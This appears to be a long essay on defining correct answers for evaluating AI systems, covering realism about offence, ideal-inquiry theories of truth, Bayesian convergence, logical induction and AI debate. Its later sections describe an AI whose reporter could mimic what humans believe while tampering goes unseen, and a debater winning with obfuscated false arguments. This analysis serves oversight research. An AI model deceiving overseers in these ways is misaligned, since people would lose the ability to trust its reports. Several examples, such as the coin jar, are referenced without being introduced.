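On a realist view, the remark either is or isn't offensive, and one side is wrong. People do argue about offence as though somebody could be mistaken, and they sometimes decide that they used to be wrong. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people's different ways of life explain deep moral disagreement better than differences in how well they perceive moral facts. That is a serious objection, but disagreement alone cannot refute realism, since people have also disagreed for centuries about plain facts.

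If realism is right, the raters' votes are evidence of whether the remark is offensive, but the share of votes is not the probability that it is. Suppose each rater is right 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. The 20-vote margin then gives odds of (0.6 / 0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, that the remark is offensive. If the raters share a prejudice, the same votes might be almost no evidence. The system should therefore report and explain its own probability that the remark is offensive, and give the 60–40 split separately as evidence. An evaluator who cannot establish whether the remark is offensive has no basis for marking either answer wrong.

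Relativists hold that the answer is true or false only relative to a standard. This would explain how two people can contradict each other about whether coriander is delicious without either making a mistake, which philosophers call faultless disagreement. A common objection is that if each person is only reporting what follows from their own standard, they are not contradicting each other.

For a relativist, each standard needs its own answer key. Suppose the remark quotes a slur in order to condemn it. One website's rules count every use of a slur as offensive, and another's exempt quotation. A system that assigns a 60% probability to "offensive" has a Brier score of 0.16 under the first website's rules and 0.36 under the second's. A system that names the rules and assigns 95% under the first and 5% under the second scores 0.0025 on both. So the system should state which standard it is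 using, and give more than one answer if the person asking hasn't chosen a standard. If a website adopted the rule that a remark is offensive when most of its users say so, their vote would be direct evidence of the correct answer, but only because of that rule.

Others think there is no fact to find, because "that's offensive" expresses disapproval rather than describing anything. This would explain why further information so often fails to end the argument, but it is hard to reconcile with how people reason. From "if the remark is offensive, the moderator should remove it" and "the remark is offensive", it follows that the moderator should remove it, and logicians usually explain such inferences by saying that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Mackie avoided this difficulty by holding that moral claims describe the world but are all false. If an answer key were based on his view,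 a system could get full marks by answering "no" whenever anybody asked whether an act was wrong, but its answers would be useless to a moderator.

If no fact settles a question, an evaluator cannot measure a system's accuracy on it. The evaluator can still score how well the system predicts people's reactions and whether its supporting claims are true, such as a claim about what a word meant in 1950. The system should describe the split and the reasons on each side without assigning either side a probability of being true.

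Evaluators rarely know which of these views is right, so a single accuracy figure for a mixture of questions is hard to interpret. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) scores models separately on items where raters agreed and items where they didn't, which at least keeps results on disputed items visible. But the split doesn't show why raters disagreed, and different disputes may need different treatment. For example, whether a lobster feels pain in boiling water doesn't seem to depend on the standards of the person asking. If 60 of 100 biologists think it does, a system that answers "60%" has reported the share of biologists who think so, and it would need a further reason to give 60% as the probability that the lobster feels pain.

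## Can correctness be defined as what ideal inquiry would agree on?

On one family of views, the correct answer to a question is whatever people would agree on if they carried the inquiry far enough. Suppose 60 of 100 biologists think that a lobster feels pain in boiling water and 40 do not. Perhaps they disagree only because they haven't finished investigating. In two hundred years, their successors may have better instruments and a better theory of the nervous system.

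Defining correctness as what ideal inquiry would agree on is attractive for questions whose answers can't be checked directly. The definition allows today's majority to be wrong, since it may hold a view that later investigators would reject. But it still ties correctness to things people do, such as collecting evidence and answering objections, so no correct answer lies beyond every possible investigation.

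### Three versions

The best-known version comes from the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he defined truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". One of his examples was the speed of light. One person works it out from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others in the laboratory. Their results may differ at first but converge as each person improves their method. By "fated" Peirce meant only "sure to happen". He allowed that people might perversely accept a falsehood for as long as the human race lasted. The true opinion would then be the one that some later species would reach if it investigated for long enough.

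But nothing guarantees that anyone will investigate for long enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), Peirce had moderated his view by 1908, when he took truth to be what would satisfy inquirers if they pushed inquiry to its end. Wright's *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism* (2001) gives the version that most philosophers now discuss, in which a claim is true if and only if anyone who investigated it under ideal conditions would believe it.

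Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, called truth an idealisation of rational acceptability in 1981. Rational acceptability alone wasn't enough, because three thousand years ago it was probably rational to accept that the Earth was flat, even though it wasn't. Putnam compared ideal conditions to frictionless surfaces, which physicists can approach but nobody can produce. He later denied that he had meant a single set of conditions suited to every question. To find out whether there is a chair in his study, for example, a person only needs to look while in the study, in good light, with normal eyesight and a clear head. He suggested dropping the talk of idealisation, and in the 1990s he gave up the theory. One of his later examples was the claim that there happen to be no intelligent extraterrestrials, which could be true even if nobody could ever verify it.

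Crispin Wright's version has no ideal end point. He calls a claim superassertible if people have or could get good grounds for it that would survive any amount of scrutiny and further information.

| Account | Correct answer about the sealed jar | What the account idealises |
|---|---|---|
| Peirce | The number that everyone who kept investigating would settle on | Evidence, time, methods and the community of inquirers |
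| Putnam | The number that a clear-headed person would accept after a count in good light | One observer's position and state of mind, for this question only |
| Wright | The number for which someone could get grounds that nothing would overturn | Later scrutiny and information, without a final stage |

All three accounts give 305 coins, as long as somebody could open the jar. The weighing provided good grounds for 312, but the X-ray overturned them.

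### Facts that left no trace

Peirce considered the objection that nobody can recover some facts, such as the contents of the lost books of the ancients. He replied that it is unphilosophical to suppose that any clear question would stay unanswered if investigation went far enough. He pointed out that a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of.

That reply works well for things that are merely remote, such as uranium in a distant region of space, but less well for the number of sentences Jane Austen wrote on 17 November 1807. Starlight carries information about the star, but perhaps nothing that exists today carries any information about that number, in which case a billion years of research wouldn't recover it.

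Part of the difficulty is logical. Suppose that ideal inquirers would have no good reason to believe either that Austen wrote ten sentences that day or that she didn't. By the definition, "she wrote ten" is not true, because they wouldn't believe it. If a claim isn't true, its negation is, so "she did not write ten" must be true. But then the inquirers would believe that, and we supposed they wouldn't. Wright shows that this problem affects any account that makes truth depend on available evidence. His solution is to stop assuming that evidence for a claim either is or isn't available. This means giving up the law of excluded middle, as intuitionist mathematicians do. That is a serious drawback for a historian, who would like to say that Austen either wrote ten sentences that day or didn't.

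Cheryl Misak, a philosopher who defends Peirce, offers a weaker reading, on which he explained what people commit themselves to when they assert something. She does not try to define truth. According to *Truth, pragmatic theory of* (Heney, 2022), she describes the enterprise as "exploring truth's role in assertion, belief, and inquiry". For example, someone who asserts that Austen wrote ten sentences commits herself to keeping that belief responsive to evidence and to expecting that it would stand up however long anyone investigated. If she found that she believed it for reasons unconnected with the facts, she would start to doubt it.

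Lost evidence isn't a problem for this reading, because a person can make a commitment that nobody will ever test. But the reading doesn't tell an evaluator what makes "ten" the right answer. Misak also doesn't always keep to this reading. *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist* (Misak, 2026) describes truth itself as indefeasible belief, meaning belief that no further investigation or debate would overturn, which is much closer to a definition.

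Putnam's example of the study suggests another response. If the problem is that today's inquirers are badly placed, we can imagine someone better placed, such as a visitor who stood behind Austen in 1807 and counted.

### When the investigation changes the answer

Suppose Austen wrote ten sentences that day, but a visitor would have distracted her into stopping after eight. The visitor would then have believed, correctly, that she wrote eight. If the right answer is whatever the visitor would have believed, it is eight, even though she actually wrote ten.

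The conditional fallacy is defining a fact by what would happen in circumstances that would change that fact. Wright's example is the claim that ideal conditions for inquiry will never exist. The claim is probably true, but nobody working under ideal conditions would believe it, so Peirce's definition makes it false.

Wright also generalises an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. The definition is supposed to hold in every possible situation, so we can apply it to the claim "conditions are ideal".

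1. In any situation where conditions were ideal, this claim would be true, so by the definition the people investigating it there would believe it.
2. Therefore, if conditions were ideal, people who investigated the claim would believe it.
3. By the definition, that is all it takes for the claim to be true.
4. Therefore, conditions are ideal already.

Putnam's version avoids this argument if the conditions for judging a claim differ from the conditions for judging whether those conditions hold, though Wright doubts that they always differ. It still faces the simpler problem, as the example of the visitor shows. Wright offers superassertibility as a better kind of idealisation, but it also depends on what would happen if people learned more. For example, "Nobody will ever look inside the jar" may be true, but looking inside to learn more would make it false.

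A natural fix is to have the ideal inquirers judge our situation instead of their own. We would then ask the visitor how many sentences Austen wrote on the day when nobody visited her. This is the right question, but the visitor can no longer answer it by counting.

### Truths that nobody ever knows

A short proof poses a problem for every view that implies all truths can be known. Frederic Fitch published it in 1963 to protect a definition of value from a form of the conditional fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), an anonymous referee had sent him the proof in 1945, and sixty years later researchers identified the referee as the logician Alonzo Church.

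Suppose that someone melts down a jar of 305 coins before anybody has counted them.

1. Assume that every truth could be known by somebody at some time.
2. Suppose that the jar held 305 coins and that nobody ever knows this.
3. Then the following longer claim is true: "The jar held 305 coins, and nobody ever knows that it did."
4. By the assumption in line 1, somebody could know the longer claim.
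5. That person would know both halves of it, and so would know that the jar held 305 coins.
6. But whatever a person knows is true, so the second half would be true, and nobody would ever know that the jar held 305 coins.
7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so nobody could know the longer claim, which contradicts line 4.

So the fairly modest view that every truth could be known implies the absurd view that every truth is known by somebody at some time. In symbols, where K*p* means that somebody at some time knows *p* and ◇ means "it is possible that", if *p* → ◇K*p* for every *p*, then *p* → K*p* for every *p*.

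Intuitionists can accept every step of the proof except the last, because in their logic "there is no unknown truth" doesn't imply "every truth is known". But they must still accept that if nobody ever knows a claim, the claim is false. If nobody ever knows how many coins were in the jar, it follows that the jar didn't hold 305 coins, or 304, or any other number.

Dorothy Edgington replied in 1985 that a person in a different possible situation could know the longer claim about ours. If somebody had counted the coins, that person could have known that in our situation there were 305 and nobody knew. Timothy Williamson objected that nothing connects this merely possible person with our situation, so it is unclear how they could think about it in particular. The visitor who had to judge a day without visitors faces much the same difficulty.

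Others restrict the principle. Neil Tennant applies it only to claims that somebody could know without contradiction, which critics find arbitrary. In 2001, Michael Dummett made a more principled proposal, which defines truth by knowability for simple claims and builds up the rest by the usual rules, so that "A and B" is true when A is true and B is true. "The jar held 305 coins" is then true because somebody could have known it, and nobody needs to be able to know the longer claim as a whole. Other philosophers have derived similar paradoxes from restricted principles with some further assumptions, and the encyclopedia reports no consensus on where the original proof goes wrong, if it does.

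A restriction of this kind would matter little for scoring a learned system, since few people ask a system to name a fact that nobody will ever know. The weaker reading of Peirce also remains defensible. Anyone who asserted "the jar held 305 coins and nobody will ever know it" would undermine their own assertion, because asserting the first half implies that the speaker has good grounds for it.

### Which inquiry is the ideal one?

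Peirce assumed that different investigations would reach the same conclusion, but they may not if they use different standards. Suppose one school of biologists counts an animal as feeling pain if it tends its wounds, and another requires a certain brain structure. Each school could collect data forever without changing its verdict on lobsters, because no measurement conflicts with its standard. Putnam required that ideal conditions never justify both a claim and its negation, but stating this requirement doesn't give either school a reason to change its standard.

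We could say that a claim is correct if every reasonable line of inquiry would end by accepting it, incorrect if every one would reject it, and otherwise neither. In Misak's example, she has $1,000 to give away, and there may be no truth about whether it should go to Oxfam, the local food bank or Doctors Without Borders. It can still be true that the money should go to one of the three and false that it should go to a white supremacist group. The definition seems right for charity, but it would also mean that there is no correct answer about whether the lobster suffers if two reasonable lines of inquiry could disagree forever. That is hard to believe, because the lobster presumably either suffers or doesn't.

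The definition becomes circular if we rule out one of the schools by saying that ideal inquirers would use the right standard, where "right" means that it leads to the truth. Truth is then defined as what people would believe if they reached the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that defining truth as what God would know makes it no easier to understand.

To avoid circularity, the definition has to describe ideal conditions without mentioning truth. It might specify a thousand scientists, ten thousand years and every surviving document. But if all of the scientists' instruments had the same undetected fault, they would agree on a false answer, and the definition would count it as correct.

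The philosopher David Wiggins, whose work Misak discusses, says that agreement is a mark of truth only if the best explanation of the agreement is that the claim is true. People agree that the Earth is round because of evidence such as the Pole Star, which is high in the sky in the far north and out of sight in the south. Flat-earthers also agree with one another, but Misak explains their agreement by conspiracy theories and politics. This account is useful for judging when agreement is good evidence, but it can't also define truth, because it uses the truth of the claim to explain the agreement. Wiggins and Misak accept this, since they are listing the characteristics of truth rather than defining it in other terms.

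Wright would keep ideal agreement as an account of what truth consists in, but only for certain subjects. It makes little sense to call a joke funny if nobody, however well placed, could ever appreciate it, and on many views the same is true of morality. He argues that for subjects where every truth could be recognized by somebody, truth may simply be superassertibility. This seems the most defensible definition in this section, but it doesn't cover coins, stars or Austen's sentences.

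### Definitions built for learned systems

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a modern version of ideal inquiry called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Suppose Nora has an hour to answer a question and can consult a machine. The machine answers each of her questions exactly as she would if she had an hour and a machine of the same kind. The HCH answer to the original question is whatever Nora would say.

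This amounts to a hierarchy of Noras. Suppose the question is how many of a million PDF files contain a certain number. Nora divides the files into ten groups of 100,000 and asks the machine about each group. Each of the ten imagined Noras divides her group into ten, and this continues until a million Noras have one file each. Counting Nora and every level below her, 1,111,111 people work for an hour each, or about 127 years in total. This process defines an answer even if nobody carries it out, and a developer might train a system to predict the result.

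HCH idealises time and reasoning but not evidence. If Nora knows only the weights of the jar and the coins, so do all of her copies, and HCH will answer 312 when the truth is 305. It also cannot recover how many sentences Austen wrote. If nobody ever knows what the melted jar held, no copy of Nora could have good grounds for any answer.

The conditional fallacy applies here too. Suppose someone asks how many assistants Nora has consulted today. The real Nora has consulted none, but a Nora in the hierarchy might truthfully say ten. The repair works well in this case, because the question can specify the Nora outside the hierarchy and describe her circumstances.

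More than one answer can also satisfy the definition of HCH. If Nora passes every question on unchanged and repeats the reply, any answer fits, since she would say 312 or 305 if the machine did. Limiting the number of levels solves this, because the Noras at the bottom then have to answer alone. The result still depends on who fills Nora's role. A hierarchy of Catholic bishops and a hierarchy of utilitarian economists would probably disagree about euthanasia however many levels they had.

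HCH avoids circularity because its definition doesn't mention truth. But for the same reason, it can give a wrong answer. Since every copy is Nora, any false belief she starts with is likely to appear at every level.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where relying on human judgement would be dangerous. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by choosing long sequences of actions that people cannot follow. People see only the camera's picture, which would look the same if someone had tampered with the camera and taken the diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show, so its internal state may include information about the tampering. The researchers want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

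People can supply training answers only for cases simple enough for them to understand. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases. A direct translator converts the AI's own information into an answer, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video. If the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people made mistakes in the training answers, training would favour the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

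If "correct" means what careful people would conclude from the video given unlimited time, the human simulator could be correct even though the diamond has gone. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to gather better evidence by installing more cameras, but not enough, because a more capable system might find ways to make that footage misleading too. An ideal inquiry would need access to the information inside the AI, which is what they are trying to obtain. They treat the diamond's location as an objective matter that people understand perfectly well, so they need no idealised definition of correctness for this question.

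Questions about what is good may be different. Christiano and colleagues suggest that honest answers to even very narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a powerful AI. For example, if Nora doesn't know what a good future would be like, she could delegate the decision to a version of herself who has had another safe day to think about it. That version could do the same, and so on for 1,000 days, while answers to the narrow questions would show whether anyone had harmed or deceived her along the way.

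This suits Wright's view that ideal agreement works best for subjects such as morality, but some of the objections still apply. Nora's values on day 1,000 may depend on the order in which she happened to read her books. She might also go wrong without noticing. If she has a 0.1% chance each day of making a mistake that spoils her later judgement, her chance of avoiding one for all 1,000 days is only 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Anyone who defines the good future as whatever Nora chooses on day 1,000 cannot call this a risk, because that definition makes her choice correct whatever it is.

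### Ideal agreement as a target

An evaluator can use ideal agreement as evidence of correctness without defining correctness by it. For example, a developer could train a system to predict what biologists would conclude about certain animals after a month with all the relevant papers and good assistants. The developer could then pay biologists to do this for a random sample of questions and check how often the predictions matched their conclusions. Those conclusions would be evidence about the animals, and the evaluator would still have to decide how strong that evidence was.

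The difference affects the probabilities. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that the biologists would conclude that lobsters feel pain. It also gives a 90% chance that lobsters feel pain if the biologists would say yes, and a 20% chance if they would say no. The probability that lobsters feel pain is then

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76.

If the biologists' conclusion defined the correct answer, a month of good work could not lead them to a wrong one. The 90% would have to be 100% and the 20% would have to be 0%, so the result would be exactly 80%.

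The *DeepFact* researchers could measure how much the experts improved, and how many errors remained, only because they had a separate record of the answers. If they had defined correct answers as whatever the experts concluded after the last round of challenges, the experts would have scored 100%.

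## Do inquirers and procedures in fact converge on the truth?

Careful inquirers' conclusions are evidence of correctness only if people who start with different opinions tend to reach the same one, and if that opinion tends to be true. Most of the theorems about when this happens concern Bayesians, who start with a probability for every claim, called a prior. They revise it by conditioning on evidence, which means discarding the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) traces the idea that more information brings forecasters together back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937. The idea became popular because it gives personal probabilities an element of objectivity.

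### When opinions merge

Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, but nobody knows this. Ravi considers every possible chance of heads equally likely, while Lena suspects that the coin favours heads. Statisticians would call their priors Beta(1, 1) and Beta(8, 2). With a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(*a* + heads so far) / (*a* + *b* + tosses so far),

so Ravi starts at 50% and Lena at 80%.

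| Tosses | Heads | Ravi's probability | Lena's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 3 | 33.3% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 30 | 30.4% | 34.5% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% | 30.5% |

Lena's prior has the same effect as ten imaginary tosses with eight heads, and a thousand real tosses outweigh it.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that opinions merge like this in far more complicated cases. In the formal statement in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), Ravi and Lena's largest disagreement across all future events shrinks to zero as evidence accumulates. These events range from the next toss to a pattern in the whole endless sequence.

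The theorem requires Ravi and Lena to see the same evidence and condition on it. Lena must also not give probability zero to anything that Ravi considers possible. Ravi is then certain that her opinions will merge with his, and if this last condition also holds the other way round, she is certain of it too. Someone who is sure that the coin is fair fails this condition. He gives probability zero to a long-run share of heads below 40%, and he will still say 50% after a million tosses.

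The remaining condition is countable additivity, which requires the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) notes that the theorem fails for some opinions that lack this property.

In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, Gaifman and Snir (1982) proved a similar result for hypotheses stated in a formal language. The language contains arithmetic and terms for observations, so it can express claims such as "heads comes up infinitely often". They call two priors equally dogmatic if they give probability zero to the same sentences. Under certain general conditions, the probabilities updated from equally dogmatic priors approach each other with probability 1 as the evidence grows, and the probability of a true hypothesis approaches 1 if it did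 not start at zero.

If a prior gives a true hypothesis probability zero, no evidence can raise it, so an inquirer would like a prior that rules out as little as possible. Gaifman and Snir show that less dogmatic priors, which rule out less, are harder to define. For any prior that their language can define, there is a less dogmatic one that is more complex.

### Agreement on a false figure

Now suppose Ravi and Lena never see the coin. They rely on an electronic counter, which records a tenth of all tails as heads. Of every 1,000 tosses, about 300 land heads and the counter records 70 of the 700 tails as heads, so it shows 370 heads. Ravi's probability of heads is then 37.0% and Lena's is 37.4%, and with more tosses both approach 37%.

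They have satisfied every condition of the theorem, yet they agree on a figure that is 7 points too high. Their forecasts of the counter's records are excellent, but they mistakenly gave no probability to the counter being faulty, so they treat its records as the tosses themselves.

Allowing for a fault in the counter would make Ravi and Lena more cautious, but it would not tell them the coin's true chance of heads. If the coin lands heads with chance *h* and the counter misreads a share *e* of tails as heads, the recorded share of heads is *h* + *e*(1 − *h*). This equals 37% if *h* is 30% and *e* is 10%, but also if *h* is 37% and the counter is perfect, or if *h* is 10% and *e* is 30%. No number of records can distinguish these cases. If Ravi and Lena trusted the counter to different degrees at the start, they could therefore disagree forever about the coin even while agreeing completely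 about future records.

Statisticians call this problem nonidentifiability. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) gives the example of someone who has to say whether a coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter after hearing only the results of tosses. Nielsen and Stewart's *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* notes that convergence to the truth fails for hypotheses that even infinitely many observations would not settle. The hypothesis that lobsters feel pain could be one of them.

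The counter is easier to check, because somebody can watch 200 tosses and compare them with its records. This gives a new kind of evidence, which more of the counter's records would not provide.

### Betting against two forecasters

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover forecasters who disagree about what is possible. In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) imagines two forecasters who agree about everything except two events. The first gives one event a probability of one in a million and the other a probability of zero, and the second does the reverse. The theorem does not apply to them, even though their forecasts hardly differ.

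Vovk's own version avoids this restriction by adding a sceptic who bets against both forecasters. Suppose Ravi says 50% before every toss, Lena says 80%, and neither ever learns. The sceptic starts with $1 to bet against Ravi and $1 to bet against Lena, and bets against each at odds that forecaster considers fair.

| | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| The sceptic's money against Ravi is multiplied by | 4/3 | 2/3 |
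| The sceptic's money against Lena is multiplied by | 5/6 | 5/3 |
| The product of the two sums is multiplied by | 10/9 | 10/9 |

Ravi thinks his bet is fair because 0.5 × 4/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 1, and Lena thinks hers is fair because 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 5/3 = 1. But the product of the sceptic's two amounts of money grows by a ninth on each toss, however the coin lands. After 100 tosses the product is about 38,000, so at least one of the amounts is at least $194. Vovk proves in general that either the forecasts converge or the sceptic can win unlimited money from at least one of the forecasters.

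He suggests that this connects two theories of truth, since testing forecasts against reality forces the surviving ones to agree, much as Peirce expected. The connection covers only claims on which somebody can settle a bet. Forecasts can also survive the bets without being accurate. If a coin lands heads 30% of the time, this sceptic would ruin Lena but lose money to Ravi, even though Ravi's 50% is also wrong. Vovk calls it a big disadvantage that the theorem describes only the limit and gives no rate of convergence.

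### Must a Bayesian expect to succeed?

In the theorems about priors, "with probability 1" refers to the believer's own probability. A Bayesian has to be certain of reaching the truth about any claim that the full sequence of observations would settle, just as the forecaster in Dawid's 1982 theorem had to be certain of her own calibration. Belot argues that this forces Bayesians into a kind of arrogance.

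Suppose Irina gets a report each year on whether a volcano erupted that year, and wants to know whether its eruptions will ever stop for good. She is open-minded, meaning that whatever the record so far, enough quiet years would make her at least 50% confident that the eruptions will stop for good, and enough eruptions would bring her confidence back below 50%.

Suppose the volcano stays quiet until Irina's probability that the eruptions will stop for good reaches 50%, then erupts every year until her probability drops below 50%, and repeats this cycle forever. The eruptions never stop for good, yet her probability that they will returns to at least 50% infinitely often. Belot shows that every open-minded prior fails in this way on some records. Irina can know this, but she must still give probability zero to the whole set of records on which she would fail. Changing her prior would not help,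 because no prior succeeds on every record.

Belot adds that such records are typical, in a sense that a game illustrates. Two players take turns extending the record, each adding as many years as they like. A kind of record is typical if the second player can produce one however the first player plays. The second player can defeat Irina by adding enough quiet years and then enough eruptions on every turn.

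This notion of "typical" is open to question. Nielsen and Stewart point out that a fair coin's share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, yet the sequences in which this happens are exceptional by this standard. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* calls the topological conditions behind Belot's criticism self-defeating, because they would themselves require extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. It proposes that modesty should mean letting new facts resolve disputes.

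Nielsen and Stewart think that this reply misses Belot's best argument. He needs to claim only that Irina may reasonably doubt her eventual success, not that she must, since Bayesianism forbids her to doubt it. They accept the argument and relax countable additivity, as Elga (2015) had proposed in *Bayesian humility*. De Finetti had already objected to that axiom because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Each ticket would need the same probability, so the total would be zero if that probability were zero and infinite if it were positive, but never one. Without the axiom, a person can call the lottery fair, and Irina can give a positive probability to being defeated.

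But Gong et al. show that the "modest" probabilities in these proposals can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, which seems worse than the immodesty the proposals were meant to avoid.

In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger argues that most of the worry disappears if we treat convergence as a claim about large but finite numbers of observations. This is the most useful reply for an evaluator, since nobody has an infinite record. But it limits the evaluator to questions that a finite record can settle, such as whether there will be an eruption in the next hundred years, and excludes questions such as whether the eruptions will ever stop for good.

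### Forecasters who pass the same tests

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, obtained convergence without assuming anything about what the forecasters believe about themselves. He asked only whether their forecasts match what happens.

His test of calibration is much stricter than the usual one. An examiner may select days by any computable rule that, as in his 1982 theorem, uses only what is known before each day's outcome. On every infinite selection, the gap between the average forecast and the share of wet days must shrink to zero in the long run. Suppose it rains only on even-numbered days. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall but fails this test, because the examiner can select just those days.

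Dawid proved that if two computable forecasting systems both pass on the same sequence of outcomes, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero. The main idea of the proof is short:

1. Suppose that one system's forecast exceeds the other's by at least 10 percentage points on infinitely many days.
2. A computer can run both systems, so the examiner can select exactly those days before knowing whether it will rain.
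3. On the selected days, the systems' average forecasts stay at least 10 points apart.
4. The share of wet days cannot approach both averages, so at least one system fails the test.

For example, if the averages on those days are 70% and 55%, and it rains on 55% of them, the system that averaged 70% has failed. The two systems don't need to share a prior, and they can disagree about what would have happened in any other sequence of weather.

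A calibrated forecaster may know very little, as Ann's constant 50% showed. But this result means that if two systems have the same information and pass every computable test, their forecasts must converge. Dawid suggests treating the forecasts they approach as the correct objective probabilities for the sequence being forecast. "70% was the right confidence" would then be more than one forecaster's opinion.

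These probabilities depend on the information that the systems use. Suppose half of all days are wet, and past weather doesn't help predict which ones. A system that uses only past weather should assign a 50% chance of rain every day. Another that also uses a barometer might assign 90% on some days and 10% on others. Both can pass the tests suited to their information. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, points out that a person could believe the weather is determined in advance and still accept 50% as the objective probability given the information available.

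Dawid notes that no computable procedure can find the agreed forecasts for every sequence, and that for some sequences there may be no forecasts that pass all the tests. A definitive test would usually need infinitely many observations.

The last step of the argument also depends on knowing the outcomes. Suppose one system assigns a probability of 80%, and another 40%, to each of 100 claims that a species of crustacean feels pain. An examiner can select the claims on which they disagree but cannot count how many are true, so neither system ever fails the examiner's test. Both could be coherent and consistent with every observation, yet still differ by 40 percentage points.

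### A market in mathematical claims

Bayesians have difficulty with mathematical claims, even those a computer could eventually check. Whether the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7 follows from the definition of π, so a coherent Bayesian has to give the claim a probability of 0 or 1 immediately. A real reasoner who has not done the calculation, and may never be able to, would sensibly say 10%.

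*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm simulates a market in which a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price serves as the claim's probability. The traders are computer programs with limited budgets, and over time every program that runs reasonably fast joins the market.

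For instance, a trader might notice that the market charges 30 cents for each claim of the form "this digit of π is a 7", although only about one in ten has paid out. It would make an average profit of 20 cents a share by selling one share in each. If the market went on charging 30 cents, the trader's profits would grow without limit while its possible losses stayed bounded. The market has to set prices that no fast trader can exploit like this.

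Each day the market collects the traders' strategies, which specify how much each trader will buy or sell at any price. Nobody can profit by buying at $1 or selling at $0. The amounts traded must change continuously with the price, so at some price from $0 to $1 the traders as a group can gain almost nothing, whether the claim is true or false. A fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to many claims at once. A separate program keeps searching for proofs and outputs what it finds, which limits how the remaining claims can turn out.

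Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every claim converges, approaching $1 if the claim is provable and $0 if it is refutable. In the limit, the prices obey the probability axioms. Prices can also become accurate before anyone finds a proof. If a fast program can list an endless series of provable claims, the prices approach $1 along the series, even when each proof takes far longer to find than the claim takes to write down.

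The calibration results are a little weaker. In a series of claims that the axioms decide and the market prices near 70%, the share that are true repeatedly returns to about 70% but can drift away in between. If proofs and refutations arrive soon enough for traders to learn from each claim before the next, the average error shrinks to zero.

Some claims are undecidable, meaning that the chosen axioms neither prove nor refute them. Their prices settle strictly between $0 and $1, and two markets of the same kind can end at different prices, so convergence for these claims shows only that each market's prices have stabilized.

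The theory gives no useful bound on how quickly prices converge, and no computable bound is possible. If a program could calculate how long to wait before each price came within 10 cents of its final value, it could use the prices at those times to separate all provable claims from all refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for axioms that include ordinary arithmetic. The market algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice. It shows that a computable reasoner can have sensible opinions about undecided mathematics, but the theorems about the market do not bound how far today's price for a given theorem is from its limit.

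### Debate between models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. Two copies of an AI system argue for opposing answers and stop after a fixed number of turns. A person then reads the exchange and chooses a winner, and training rewards the copy that won.

A simplified chess problem shows how debate might help a weak judge. Suppose a system claims that White can force checkmate within 20 moves. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are around 10⁵⁹ possible lines of play, far too many to check. In a debate, one debater plays White and the other Black, and the judge only has to see whether the game ends in checkmate. If both debaters play perfectly, White will win within 20 moves only if the claim is true, so one game of at most 40 turns settles it.

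The general theorem uses computational complexity theory. A judge who can do only short calculations, helped by a single untrusted adviser, can verify an answer that has a short proof, such as the solution to a puzzle. With two perfect debaters and a number of rounds that grows moderately with the size of the question, the same judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

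*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any theory of this kind should put learning at its centre, and cautions against concluding that people could supervise models on all such problems. That seems right, because the theorem assumes that the debaters already play perfectly, while real debaters have to learn from the judge's decisions. The theorem also assumes that the judge never misreads the final position.

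Debate can also fail when nobody can find the flaw in an argument for a false answer, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a debater defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may have good reason to think the answer is false, but has to point to the faulty step. A step chosen at random will be the faulty one in about one debate in 1,000. In the rest, the judge examines a sound step and rules for the dishonest debater. The judge can't reject every long argument with no visible flaw, because many of them are correct.

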